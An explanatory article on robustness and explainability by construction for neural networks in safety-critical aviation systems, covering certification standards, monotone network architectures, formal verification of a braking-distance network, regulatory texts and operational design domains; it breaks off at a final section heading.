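# Robustness and explainability by construction in safety-critical neural networks

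## Safety-critical systems and why trained networks are hard to approve

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include an airliner's flight controls, a car's brakes and the pump that meters a drug into a patient's vein. Before such a system goes into use, its manufacturer normally has to show that it is acceptably safe, which means showing how it will behave, including when parts of it fail.

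Engineers fit neural networks to examples instead of writing their logic by hand. Manufacturers would like to use them in safety-critical systems because they can do things that nobody knows how to program directly, such as finding a runway in a camera image. But they are hard to approve because there is no written logic for an inspector to read. Work on robustness and explainability "by construction" is one response to this problem. Robustness means acceptable behaviour under adverse conditions, and explainability means that people can get an understandable and reliable account of how a result came about. This work aims to get both from the network's structure, its training or a component built around it, so that the case for safety does not rest on test results alone. Civil aviation shows the difficulty of approval well because its rules for conventional systems are detailed and partly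 numerical.

### Severity, probability and traceability

Aircraft engineers start by asking how each function could fail and what harm would follow, and they sort these failure conditions by severity. The worst class is "catastrophic", which in the current US definition, given in Lectromec's *Principles of EWIS System Safety*, means several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The more severe the class, the rarer the failure must be. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives official guidance on showing this for large aeroplanes in the United States. The underlying rule covers equipment and systems, so it applies to a stall warning system but not to the way the wing stalls.

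| Effect of the failure | Term for the required rarity | Average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Probable | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| No safety effect | None | no limit | E |

The figure in the top row, one in a billion per flight hour, is based on accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which limits all system failures together to 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody can check that total before analysing every system on the aircraft, so the regulators assumed about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal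 share, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same division. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, notes in its restatement of the European guidance that the figure of one hundred was arbitrary.

According to Sassofia, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to see in the operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is consistent with this. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, so the expected number of such failures is 0.06.

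This target applies to the failure condition, and a single component rarely has to meet it alone. Designers add back-ups and keep them separate, so that one fault does not disable both a component and its back-up. Under the older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, a safe design usually needs two or more such techniques together.

Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. Its failures come from mistakes made in developing it, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions arise. Regulators handle this through assurance levels, which require developers to do and document more work the more severe the failure their software could cause. DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, has five levels, from A for software that could cause a catastrophic failure to E for software with no effect on safety. Developers have 71 objectives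 to meet at level A and 26 at level D. Meeting all of them does not establish a failure rate. The industry cannot measure one for software, so in effect it accepts a disciplined process instead.

The process starts with written requirements, which developers refine into a design and then into code. For traceability, they record links in both directions, so that every requirement leads to code and tests, and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it is itself a defect, which somebody has to explain or remove. Developers also examine how the software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes.

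Finally, they measure how much of the code their tests exercised. At level C, the tests must reach every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change its outcome independently. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

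### A function fitted to examples

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean chose landing guidance from a camera in the aircraft's nose for their first joint study of neural networks in aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the follow-up study. In a simplified version of the landing system, the software receives an image of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, and returns whether a runway is in view and, if so, where its four corners lie in the image. If the runway's dimensions are known, ordinary geometry then gives the aircraft's position relative to it.

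A neural network for this task is a function y = f(x; w). Here x is the image, a list of 786,432 numbers, and y is the answer. The w stands for the weights, which are adjustable numbers inside the function, often millions of them. The function consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant b, and replaces a negative total by zero:

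h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

(Other fixed functions can replace the maximum.) The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer. Nothing in the formula is specific to runways, so whatever the network can do with them depends on the values of the weights.

Engineers find those values by training. In supervised learning, the most relevant kind here, they collect images and label each one with the right answer. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. The algorithm repeats this many times over the whole collection.

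The engineers need three separate data sets. The algorithm uses the training set to adjust the weights. The engineers use the validation set to compare candidate networks and settings and pick the best. They keep the test set out of both steps so that it can provide an unbiased estimate of performance on images that did not influence the result. A team that tries one network after another on the test set and keeps the winner has turned it into a second validation set. Cima and colleagues allow several models to be evaluated on the test data only under careful control, because uncontrolled evaluation can invalidate any guarantee based on that data.

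### What stops working

Suppose the camera team tries to follow the conventional process. They can easily write a top-level requirement, for example that the system must report each corner to within two pixels whenever a runway is in view. They must then specify what a runway looks like in terms of pixel values, which nobody can do. If somebody could, there would be little need for a network. The labelled images therefore replace much of the detailed specification. If they include no snow-covered runways, the specification omits that case, and the omission may not appear in any document. EASA (2026) accordingly treats the behaviour of a learned model as inseparable from the data and the learning process behind it.

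Traceability is also hard to establish for a trained network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any direct link between a requirement and its implementation. An engineer who removes the requirement to handle wet runways cannot tell which weights to delete, because all of them probably contribute a little to handling wet runways and to everything else the network does.

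Coverage measurements also stop being useful for neural networks. In conventional code, a test that exercises one branch leaves others untouched, so measuring coverage can expose gaps in the testing. A network runs every image through the same multiplications and additions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage.

The camera could in principle deliver 256 to the power of 786,432 different images, a number with nearly 1.9 million digits. Most of them are meaningless noise that no camera will ever record, but the realistic ones still vastly outnumber any set of labelled pictures. The network will return some answer for every image outside the set, and nobody has written down what that answer should be or what it will be. A good network interpolates sensibly between the labelled examples most of the time, but the exceptions are a problem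 in a safety-critical system.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer, although a person would see no relevant difference. In the best-known case, from 2015, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered a photograph that an image-recognition network had classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They changed the colour values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The new version looked the same to the eye, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

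Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a single unit is connected to all 786,432 inputs of the runway camera, and each weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If random noise shifts every input up or down by 0.007, the shifts mostly cancel, and the unit's total typically moves by about 0.06. If an attacker matches the direction of each shift to the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the total moves by 55. Testing with random noise would therefore not reveal the problem. The panda example matters for a landing camera even though attackers are not the main worry there. It shows that a correct answer on one image guarantees nothing about another image that looks identical, and testing covers only individual images.

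### From the V to the W

Developers of aircraft systems usually draw the conventional development process as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements through design to code. They then work up the right side, testing each piece, then the pieces together, then the whole, and compare each stage with the one at the same height on the left. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, trace the V to the "waterfall" model, in which one phase had to end before the next could begin. They consider the V a poor fit for trained systems, because developers train a network, find its errors, change the data or settings, and train it again.

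In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA keeps the V-shaped process for the conventional parts of the system and adds a parallel W-shaped process for the learned part. The goal is learning assurance, EASA's term for planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained network performs well enough on new data and under adverse conditions. For the runway camera, the steps Cima and colleagues list would be roughly as follows.

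1. The team captures the requirements. Besides the permitted error in the corners, these include the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions that the network is designed for (distance, light, weather, types of runway), and requirements on the data themselves, such as where each image came from and how accurate its labels must be.
2. It collects images of approaches that cover those conditions, labels the corners and divides the images into the three sets.
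3. It plans the learning: which measure of error to use, which network designs to try, how to choose between them, and on what hardware and software to train.
4. It trains the candidates, compares them on the validation set and repeats until one network is clearly the best. This is the first low point of the W.
5. It evaluates that one network on the test set. The team wants to know how well the performance will carry over to new images, and also which images the network gets wrong, because the safety engineers need the failures for their own analysis. This is the middle peak, and in a conventional project nothing corresponds to it.
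6. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, the second low point. That computer is usually much smaller than the one used for training, and the team may have to simplify the network to make it fit.
7. It verifies the converted network. Speed and memory use are familiar matters. The new question is whether the conversion changed any answers, since a guarantee about the network in the laboratory is worth little if a different one flies.
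8. It goes back over the data independently, to confirm that they met their requirements and that the team used each set only for its proper purpose.
9. It checks the camera against the requirements of step 1, by conventional methods.

Steps 1 and 9 are ordinary systems engineering. The other steps replace the part of the V-model where programmers would have turned requirements into code. Records about the data now do much of what traceability did for code. They let the team trace a network back to the images and training run that produced it, but the team still cannot trace a weight to a requirement.

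It is less clear whether anyone can carry out all of this. Christensen and colleagues report criticism from other researchers that developers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft industry standard ED-324, which follows a similar W-shaped process, puts too much weight on how a network is developed and too little on evaluating the finished network. That complaint is reasonable. A good process is a decent proxy for a good product when people can also read the product, as they can with conventional code but mostly cannot with a network.

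Regulators have so far kept trained networks away from the most dangerous functions. In its 2024 guidance, which is not yet regulation, EASA said that it would at first accept no learned component containing items at level A or B, and that an applicant may not claim a lower level for the items inside a learned component. A runway camera might qualify if it only offers a cross-check to a pilot who can see the runway, but not if it guides the aircraft down through fog, where a wrong answer could destroy it. The draft of ED-324 that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is also limited to levels C and D. Their example of a network that has got through the FAA's process is a small one that recommends a cruising altitude, for which Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. The function is level D, and the pilot is free to ignore the recommendation.

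## What “shown to hold by construction” means, and who asks for it

A network with more authority than the one that recommends a cruising altitude needs stronger evidence. Engineers who offer such evidence often say that a property holds "by construction" or "by design". These phrases cover at least four different claims, and a regulator would have to check something different for each.

Before landing, for example, a crew needs to know how much runway the aircraft will take to stop. Manufacturers have physical models that calculate this braking distance, but the models are too slow to run on board, so engineers can train a small network to imitate them. Vidot (2022) examined one such network in *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse written jointly with Airbus.

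The exact stopping distance depends on speed, weight, runway and brakes in complicated ways, but worse brakes clearly should never shorten it. A function is called monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the result. If a higher number stands for worse brakes, the braking network should be monotone in that number.

### Four claims under one name

The strongest claim is based on the network's architecture, the layout that engineers fix before training sets the weights. If the last step of the braking network is max(0, ·), the network cannot return a negative distance. This is true whatever the weights are, so nobody has to inspect them, and retraining cannot undo it. Other architectures limit how much the output can change when the input changes a little.

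Another claim relies on both training and a certificate. The architecture allows bad weights, so the engineers train the network to avoid them and then check the finished network mathematically. For monotony, they could add a penalty to the loss whenever the network predicts a shorter distance for worse brakes, train it, and use a solver to check whether any violation remains. If one does, they raise the penalty and train again. The final check is essential because, as Vidot points out, penalties that only encourage monotony don't guarantee it.

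A certificate can also be statistical. In a separate experiment, Vidot trained a weighted vote of decision trees to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using a method that directly lowered a theoretical upper bound on the error under attack. The vote misclassified 26% of attacked test images when trained without any defence and 2.1% when trained on attacked images. In the second case, the upper bound was 6.5%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies to the average error over one stated distribution of alterations, so a damaging alteration of a particular image is still possible, and the thesis concludes that such systems still need verification.

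Engineers can also enforce a property from outside the network. For example, a small conventional program can compare the network's braking distance with a stored minimum and output the larger, so the combined system never reports less than the minimum, whatever the network outputs. For collision avoidance, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, go further and store the correct answer for every listed input that the network gets wrong. NASA researchers have proposed a looser version, in which a conventional function takes control when a monitor detects an unsafe situation. That guarantee depends on the monitor detecting the situation in time.

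Finally, "by design" can refer to a disciplined process. The French government launched Confiance.ai, a national programme on trust in critical systems, to develop a common approach to putting AI into industrial products. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) describes the programme's purpose from the viewpoint of the CEA, a French public research organisation that works on safety-critical software. Terrier lists AI that is "robust by construction" as one item in the analysis of a critical system, alongside data quality and the assessment of the model's uncertainty. DEEL, a project on dependable and explainable learning with its French base in Toulouse, also works on certification. Such programmes may well produce architectures and proofs. But the process itself, like DO-178C, makes errors less likely and leaves a record for an inspector without proving anything about the finished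 network.

Testing differs from all of these because it yields facts about the tested inputs, plus statistical inferences about the rest. Proof attempted after training is harder to distinguish from them. An engineer takes a network trained without the property in mind and uses a solver to check whether the property holds. If the proof succeeds, it is as good as a certificate planned from the start, but the team learns only at the end of the project whether it has a guarantee.

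### Monotony from the architecture

Suppose we allow only zero or positive weights in the unit from the previous section, h = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Let x and x′ be two inputs with xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ for every i.

1. Multiplying by a non-negative number preserves order, so wᵢxᵢ ≤ wᵢxᵢ′ for every i.
2. Adding up preserves it too, so w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≤ w₁x₁′ + … + wₙxₙ′ + b.
3. The function max(0, ·) never decreases, so h(x) ≤ h(x′).
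4. Every unit in the first layer therefore gives at least as large an output for x′ as for x. Those outputs are the inputs of the second layer, where the same steps apply, and so on up to the last layer.

Hence f(x) ≤ f(x′) for the whole network. The proof works for weights of any size, as long as their signs are right, and for any constants b. The software can keep the signs right automatically during training, for example by storing each weight as the square of a number it can adjust freely.

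The restriction still allows inputs that lower the output. A stronger headwind shortens the stop, for example, so the engineers reverse the sign of the headwind before feeding it in. If an input could act in either direction, its first-layer weights may have either sign, as long as all the other weights are non-negative. The network is then monotone in the remaining inputs, because the unrestricted input has the same value in x and x′. The property also holds when the computer rounds, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, provided that the processor adds the terms in the same sequence each time.

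However, this construction limits the network to convex functions. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two inputs is never more than the average of its values at those inputs. The function max(0, ·) is convex and increasing. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and so does applying an increasing convex function to a convex one. Every layer therefore preserves convexity, so the network is convex in all its inputs, including those whose weights can have either sign.

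A convex network can fit the effect of speed, since stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, but it fits poorly when an effect rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0, 1 and 2 millimetres of water on the runway add 0, 10 and 12 metres to the stopping distance. If a convex network is correct at 0 and 2 millimetres, it can predict at most 6 metres at 1 millimetre. To make its largest error as small as possible, it must predict 2, 8 and 14 metres, which is wrong by 2 metres at each depth. Adding units or training data cannot reduce that error.

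Engineers can avoid this limit by replacing max(0, z) with min(0, z) in some of the units. This function also never decreases, so the proof still works, but it flattens out where max(0, z) starts to rise. For example, 1 + min(0, x − 1) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Vidot warns, however, that architectures designed by hand to be monotone may be harder to train and may not perform well in practice.

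### Monotony analysed after training

The braking network in the thesis was an ordinary network that an industrial research team had already trained. It had 15 inputs and two layers, one of 30 units and one of 29. Ten of the inputs described the aircraft's four brakes. Each brake could be, from best to worst, normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released. Vidot counted one state of the four brakes as worse than another if no brake was in a better mode and at least one was in a worse mode. Vidot, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues also published the analysis as a conference paper in 2022, *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*.

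They used mixed-integer linear programming. A solver of this type receives a list of linear equations and inequalities and either finds numbers that satisfy them all or proves that none exist; some of the numbers must be whole. Most of a network is already linear, and only the step h = max(0, z) causes trouble. The standard trick adds a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value that z or −z can take:

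h ≥ z,  h ≥ 0,  h ≤ z + M(1 − a),  h ≤ M·a

If a is 1, the first and third conditions force h to equal z. If a is 0, the second and fourth force h to be 0. So the four conditions reproduce the maximum exactly.

To check monotony, the researchers put two copies of the network into the problem. Both received the same speed, weight and other conditions, but the second had worse brakes. They then used the solver to search a region of the input space for a case in which the second copy gave a shorter distance by at least a small margin. If no such case existed, monotony held throughout the region. If one did, they checked whether the region also contained a case that satisfied monotony. If it did not, monotony failed everywhere in the region. Otherwise the region was mixed, and they divided it into smaller cells and repeated both checks.

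This gives a lower and an upper bound on the share of the space in which the property fails. The lower bound includes only the cells where it always fails, and the upper bound also includes the mixed ones.

| Round | Cells in the partition | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
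| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The network violates the property in about 1.5% of the space. The analysis took less than ten hours on a laptop. Random tests would probably have found some violations too, but they would not have shown which regions are free of them. A designer could use the results to switch to a conventional calculation in the cells with violations, enforcing the property from outside the network.

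The percentage is the share of equal-sized cells that are bad, and real landings may fall into those cells much more or much less often than 1.5% of the time. An error of a few centimetres also counts the same as an error of a hundred metres, as long as both exceed the margin. Vidot proposes measuring the size of the violations as a next step.

The ten hours are also a poor predictor of how long a larger network would take. The braking network has 59 units, each with one switch, so two copies have 118 switches and 2¹¹⁸ possible settings. A solver can rule out most of these in large groups, but the number of settings doubles with every additional switch. According to Vidot, exact methods of this kind work mainly on networks with few layers, which excludes most networks that process camera images.

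An architecture with non-negative weights would have brought the figure to zero without a solver. The analysis does not include a monotone network trained for the same task, so the resulting loss of accuracy is unknown.

### How far the argument for construction goes

The case for building properties into a network starts with the limits of testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below r per hour requires about 3/r hours of failure-free testing in conditions that resemble real operation. For a target of 10⁻⁹, that is three billion hours, or fifty times the lifetime flying of the 1,000-aircraft fleet in the previous section. For a target of 10⁻⁵, which applies to "major" failures, it is 300,000 hours, which a hundred simulators could run in about four months. The statistical argument is therefore overwhelming for functions where regulators do not yet allow networks,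 but much weaker for those where they do.

A team may be unable to prove a property after training, either because it is false, as it was for the braking network, or because the solver runs out of time. Terrier considers proof about trained controllers achievable in principle but limited by the number of combinations. These are good reasons to consider before training how a property will be proved, but they don't show that the architecture has to supply the guarantee, since a team can also choose a network small enough for a solver.

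A property that comes from the architecture, by contrast, covers every input and every retrained version, which is a real advantage because developers retrain often. Yet it can reduce accuracy, and Vidot objects to imposing monotonicity over the whole input space for this reason. A braking-distance estimate that satisfies monotonicity but is often fifty metres too long may be useless to an airline. The thesis also appeals to the certification principle that safety is required of the system as a whole. An algorithm can misbehave in part of its input space if the designers show that the rest of the system prevents or contains the harm. I find this persuasive as an argument against insisting on one particular architecture, but the designers still need a guarantee that the rest of the system will prevent or contain the harm.

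The last premise, and the weakest, is that safety depends on the guaranteed property. A network can satisfy its specification and still be dangerous if the specification omits something safety requires. For example, if every weight in the monotone network were zero and the constants were set so that it always output 400 metres, the proof would still hold, because the output would never get shorter as the brakes got worse. But relying on that output could kill people whenever stopping took more than 400 metres.

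Defenders of construction can reply that testing also needs a specification, because somebody has to decide the right answer to each test case, and a wrong label does as much damage as a wrong formula. An incomplete property is also useful if the team treats it as incomplete. Monotonicity rules out one class of errors for every input, a stored minimum rules out another, and the team can then focus its tests on accuracy.

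I think this reply works for the braking network, where people know a good deal about the correct function, but less well for the runway camera. Terrier separates trained systems whose task has a formal specification, such as aircraft collision avoidance, from those whose task does not. Without a specification, engineers can still state how the input may vary, for instance in brightness, and try to prove that the output stays stable. This is useful, but a camera system with stable output can still mistake a road for a runway.

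### Whether any rule says "must"

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center write that EASA requires a "Safety-by-Design approach" for future safety-critical AI. If so, much of the preceding argument would be irrelevant to anyone seeking European approval. But the texts that might contain such a requirement have very different legal standing. The table gives their status in early October 2026.

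| Text | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | None in general; EASA may refer to it in a particular project |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of 10 November 2025 | None while it is a proposal |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | None |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard in preparation | None unless a regulator accepts it |
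| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In an act in force since August 2024; high-risk duties postponed | Binding once it applies, but only indirect for aircraft and cars |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published | Voluntary |

In Issue 2, EASA states that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It sets objectives and, where practicable, adds "anticipated" means of compliance, which EASA expects to complete as research and certification projects progress. Following the paper does not guarantee approval. However, EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how the rules apply to one project, and this can give the paper some force in that project.

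The objectives do not require properties to hold by construction. One of them, LM-10, calls for verifying the trained model against its requirements. It evidently leaves the choice of method open, since two very different methods have been offered for it. Vidot offers the monotony analysis, which begins after training, as a partial answer to the 2021 version of LM-10. Christensen and colleagues offer a lookup table that corrects the network as an answer to the 2024 version.

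Christensen and colleagues are not consistent about the requirement either. In their abstract, they write that EASA's guidelines require completely correct output over the whole list of inputs, but in their introduction they describe the same protection as exceeding EASA's requirements. They also write that developers "must" use safety by design, citing a paper from their own institute. Werner (2026), also from the German Aerospace Center, is more careful in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. He writes that EASA's concepts "enable" safety by design and that no regulatory guidelines yet exist on the tools and methods for meeting the objectives. EASA does expect a planned development process, so the claim that developers must use safety by design is fair if "by design" means only that, but wrong if it means that the network or a component around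 it must guarantee correct answers.

EASA acknowledges in Issue 2 that aviation's high safety standards push some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules that the system follows.

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA has published in draft for comment, would be the next step towards actual rules. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. These are soft law in European aviation. An acceptable means of compliance is one way to comply that EASA has agreed to in advance, and an applicant may propose another. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology, so they would be unlikely to impose one network architecture.

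A second stage would connect this general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The plan in EASA's terms of reference covers regulations on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others, and the related certification specifications. In its status paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA mentioned no second proposal and still called Issue 3 "proposed". Issue 3 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). It also renumbers the objectives, but Christensen and colleagues find the wording of LM-10 almost unchanged.

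The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is at a similar stage. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, warned in an August 2025 presentation that the number of objectives might still change. Christensen and colleagues still describe the standard as forthcoming in 2026. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition, which adds requirements where the ordinary certification rules do not cover a novel feature. It draws on EASA's earlier guidance for systems that assist a human.

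The EU's AI Act is the only text in the table that is already law. Under Article 15, providers must design and develop high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. This requirement resembles safety by design, but "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. The article also says that technical redundancy, such as a backup, can provide robustness. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a system's output. Neither article prescribes a type of model.

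These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The Act applies Article 15 to aircraft only indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to make the Commission take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet Article 15 in whatever form the aviation rules give it, and the postponed dates matter less to them than how quickly EASA works. Cars follow a similar route through their type-approval legislation. For medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024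 applies Article 15 directly.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, gives manufacturers guidance on how to argue that errors in an AI component do not create an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers may follow it voluntarily or because a customer's contract requires it. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Characterisation of AI* lists ISO/PAS 8800 in its overview of international standards.

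## The operational design domain: the conditions a claim covers

Whichever of these texts applies to a product, a claim about its network is incomplete without the conditions it covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the runway camera finds the corners to within two pixels in 99% of images taken in clear air and 60% of images taken in haze. On a test set with 10% haze, it scores 95.1%. An airline that meets haze on 40% of its approaches would get 83.4% from the same network, because the overall score depends on the proportion of images taken in haze.

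The same applies to robustness. A test may show that the predicted runway corners hardly move when brightness changes by a tenth, but that result covers only the lighting and runways in the test images. The braking network's violations occupy about 1.5% of its input space, but that share would change if the space had different limits on speed or weight.

### Inputs, conditions and data

The largest relevant set contains every input the network could receive. For the camera, most of these inputs are noise with no right answer, so nobody claims accuracy over all of them.

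The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system should work. Each condition is a situation, such as an approach to a wet runway at dusk, and corresponds to an enormous number of possible images. EASA regards the OD as a more formal version of the operating conditions that aircraft manufacturers already write down in the concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for which tasks and in what circumstances.

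The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers design the learned component to handle. It needs more detail than the OD because the team uses it to decide which data to collect and, later, to monitor inputs in flight. The collected data are a finite sample, which the team hopes is a good one.

These sets can differ in ways that matter for safety. If an approach is inside the OD but outside the ODD, the landing system must work without the network, perhaps by withholding guidance. An approach that is inside the ODD but unlike anything in the data is a bigger problem, because the network is supposed to handle it and nobody has evidence that it can.

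The terms also differ between industries. Werner points out that car manufacturers use "ODD" for the operating conditions of the whole driving system, which EASA calls the OD.

### Writing an ODD for the runway camera

Under EASA's objective DA-03, the applicant should define the parameters of the ODD and trace them, where applicable, to those of the OD. Each parameter needs a range, and the range of one may depend on the value of another. The team can add parameters that matter only to the component, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. The table gives a small invented example.

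| Parameter | Landing system (OD) | Network (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 500–5,000 m | 400–5,500 m |
| Angle of descent | 2.5–3.5° | 2.5–3.5° |
| Height of the sun | Any, including night | 5–90° above the horizon |
| Visibility | 1,500–10,000 m | 3,000–10,000 m |
| Runway surface | Paved; dry, wet or snow-covered | Paved; dry or wet |
| Image blur | Not specified | 0–2 pixels |

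The ODD must also require visibility to be at least 1.2 times the distance to the runway. Otherwise, it would include cases where the runway is 5,000 metres away but visibility is only 3,000 metres, so the camera could not see the runway. This dependency removes about 15% of the area that the two ranges alone would allow.

Most of the differences in the table make the ODD narrower than the OD. EASA accepts this where the model meets its requirements only in part of the OD. In exceptional cases, an ODD range can be wider than the OD range, as it is for distance here, if training on the extra data improves the model's performance.

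EASA also suggests that a team could stop refining the ODD once the model reaches the required performance. This is sensible, but it means that a team can improve a network's reported accuracy without changing its weights. In the opening example, removing haze from the ODD raises the score from 95.1% to 99%. The airline loses the function in haze, which may be acceptable, but the exclusion protects passengers only if the aircraft can recognise haze. Werner notes that no sensor directly measures some parameters, such as the weather in an image.

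### Cases near and beyond the limits

While defining the ODD, the team should also identify several kinds of unusual data. Engineers don't always use the terms for them consistently, but the following definitions work for the camera.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | Inside the ODD, with one parameter at a rare or extreme value | The sun is 6° above the horizon |
| Corner case | Inside the ODD, with several such values at once | Low sun, poor visibility and a blurred image |
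| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one parameter | Visibility is 1,000 m |
| Novelty | Different in a way that no parameter describes | A new solar farm reflects light beside the runway |
| Inlier | A faulty item that looks ordinary | A sharp daytime image has its corners labelled ten pixels off |

Some corner cases are infeasible because their combination of parameter values cannot occur, and a good set of dependencies excludes them. Outliers are relatively easy to handle if the aircraft can measure the parameter. A novelty is worse because it involves a parameter missing from the list, so no check against the existing ranges will find it.

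Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, likewise combine a method for capturing the parameters with a categorisation of data. They contrast this with the approach for self-driving cars, where engineers develop the ODD from driving scenarios.

### Complete data and representative data

A data set is complete if it covers the whole ODD. EASA describes a method that divides the ODD into cells and counts the data points in each. The camera's ODD has five numerical parameters and two permitted surfaces. Three intervals per numerical parameter give 3⁵ × 2 = 486 cells, and ten give 200,000. The same images could fill every cell of the coarse grid and leave most of the fine one empty, so the team should choose the grid before it sees the counts.

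Another method, principal component analysis, projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that people can plot them and look for clusters and gaps. It is quick, but a gap can disappear when other points are projected onto it. EASA relies here on MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on approving machine-learning applications. The project's results suggest that teams must assess completeness case by case with several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert judgement.

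Representativeness is a different property, which a data set has when its items are drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in operation. If low sun and a wet runway coincide on one approach in a thousand, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten examples. That proportion is right for estimating average accuracy, but ten examples are far too few to learn how the network behaves in those conditions. If a team adds a thousand more, the set becomes more useful for studying those conditions but less representative. The team can keep a separate set for rare conditions, or give the extra images less weight when it calculates the average.

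For a single parameter, standard statistics can test representativeness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of those EASA mentions, would work like this for the height of the sun:

1. For every height, find the share of images taken with the sun at or below it.
2. Find the corresponding share of real approaches, for example from flight schedules.
3. Take the largest difference between the two shares.

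With 10,000 independent images, a difference above 1.36 ÷ √10,000, or about 1.4 percentage points, would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But successive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so if the 10,000 images come from 50 approaches, the effective sample is closer to 50 and the threshold rises to about 19 percentage points.

The same problem affects the separation of training and test data. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart may be nearly identical, yet placing them in different sets would technically meet this requirement, so a careful team would assign all the frames from a flight to a single set.

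Checking each parameter separately can also miss gaps in the combinations the data covers. In a set of runway images, the distances and visibilities may each match real operations even though every hazy image shows the runway at close range.

### When the background has no parameters

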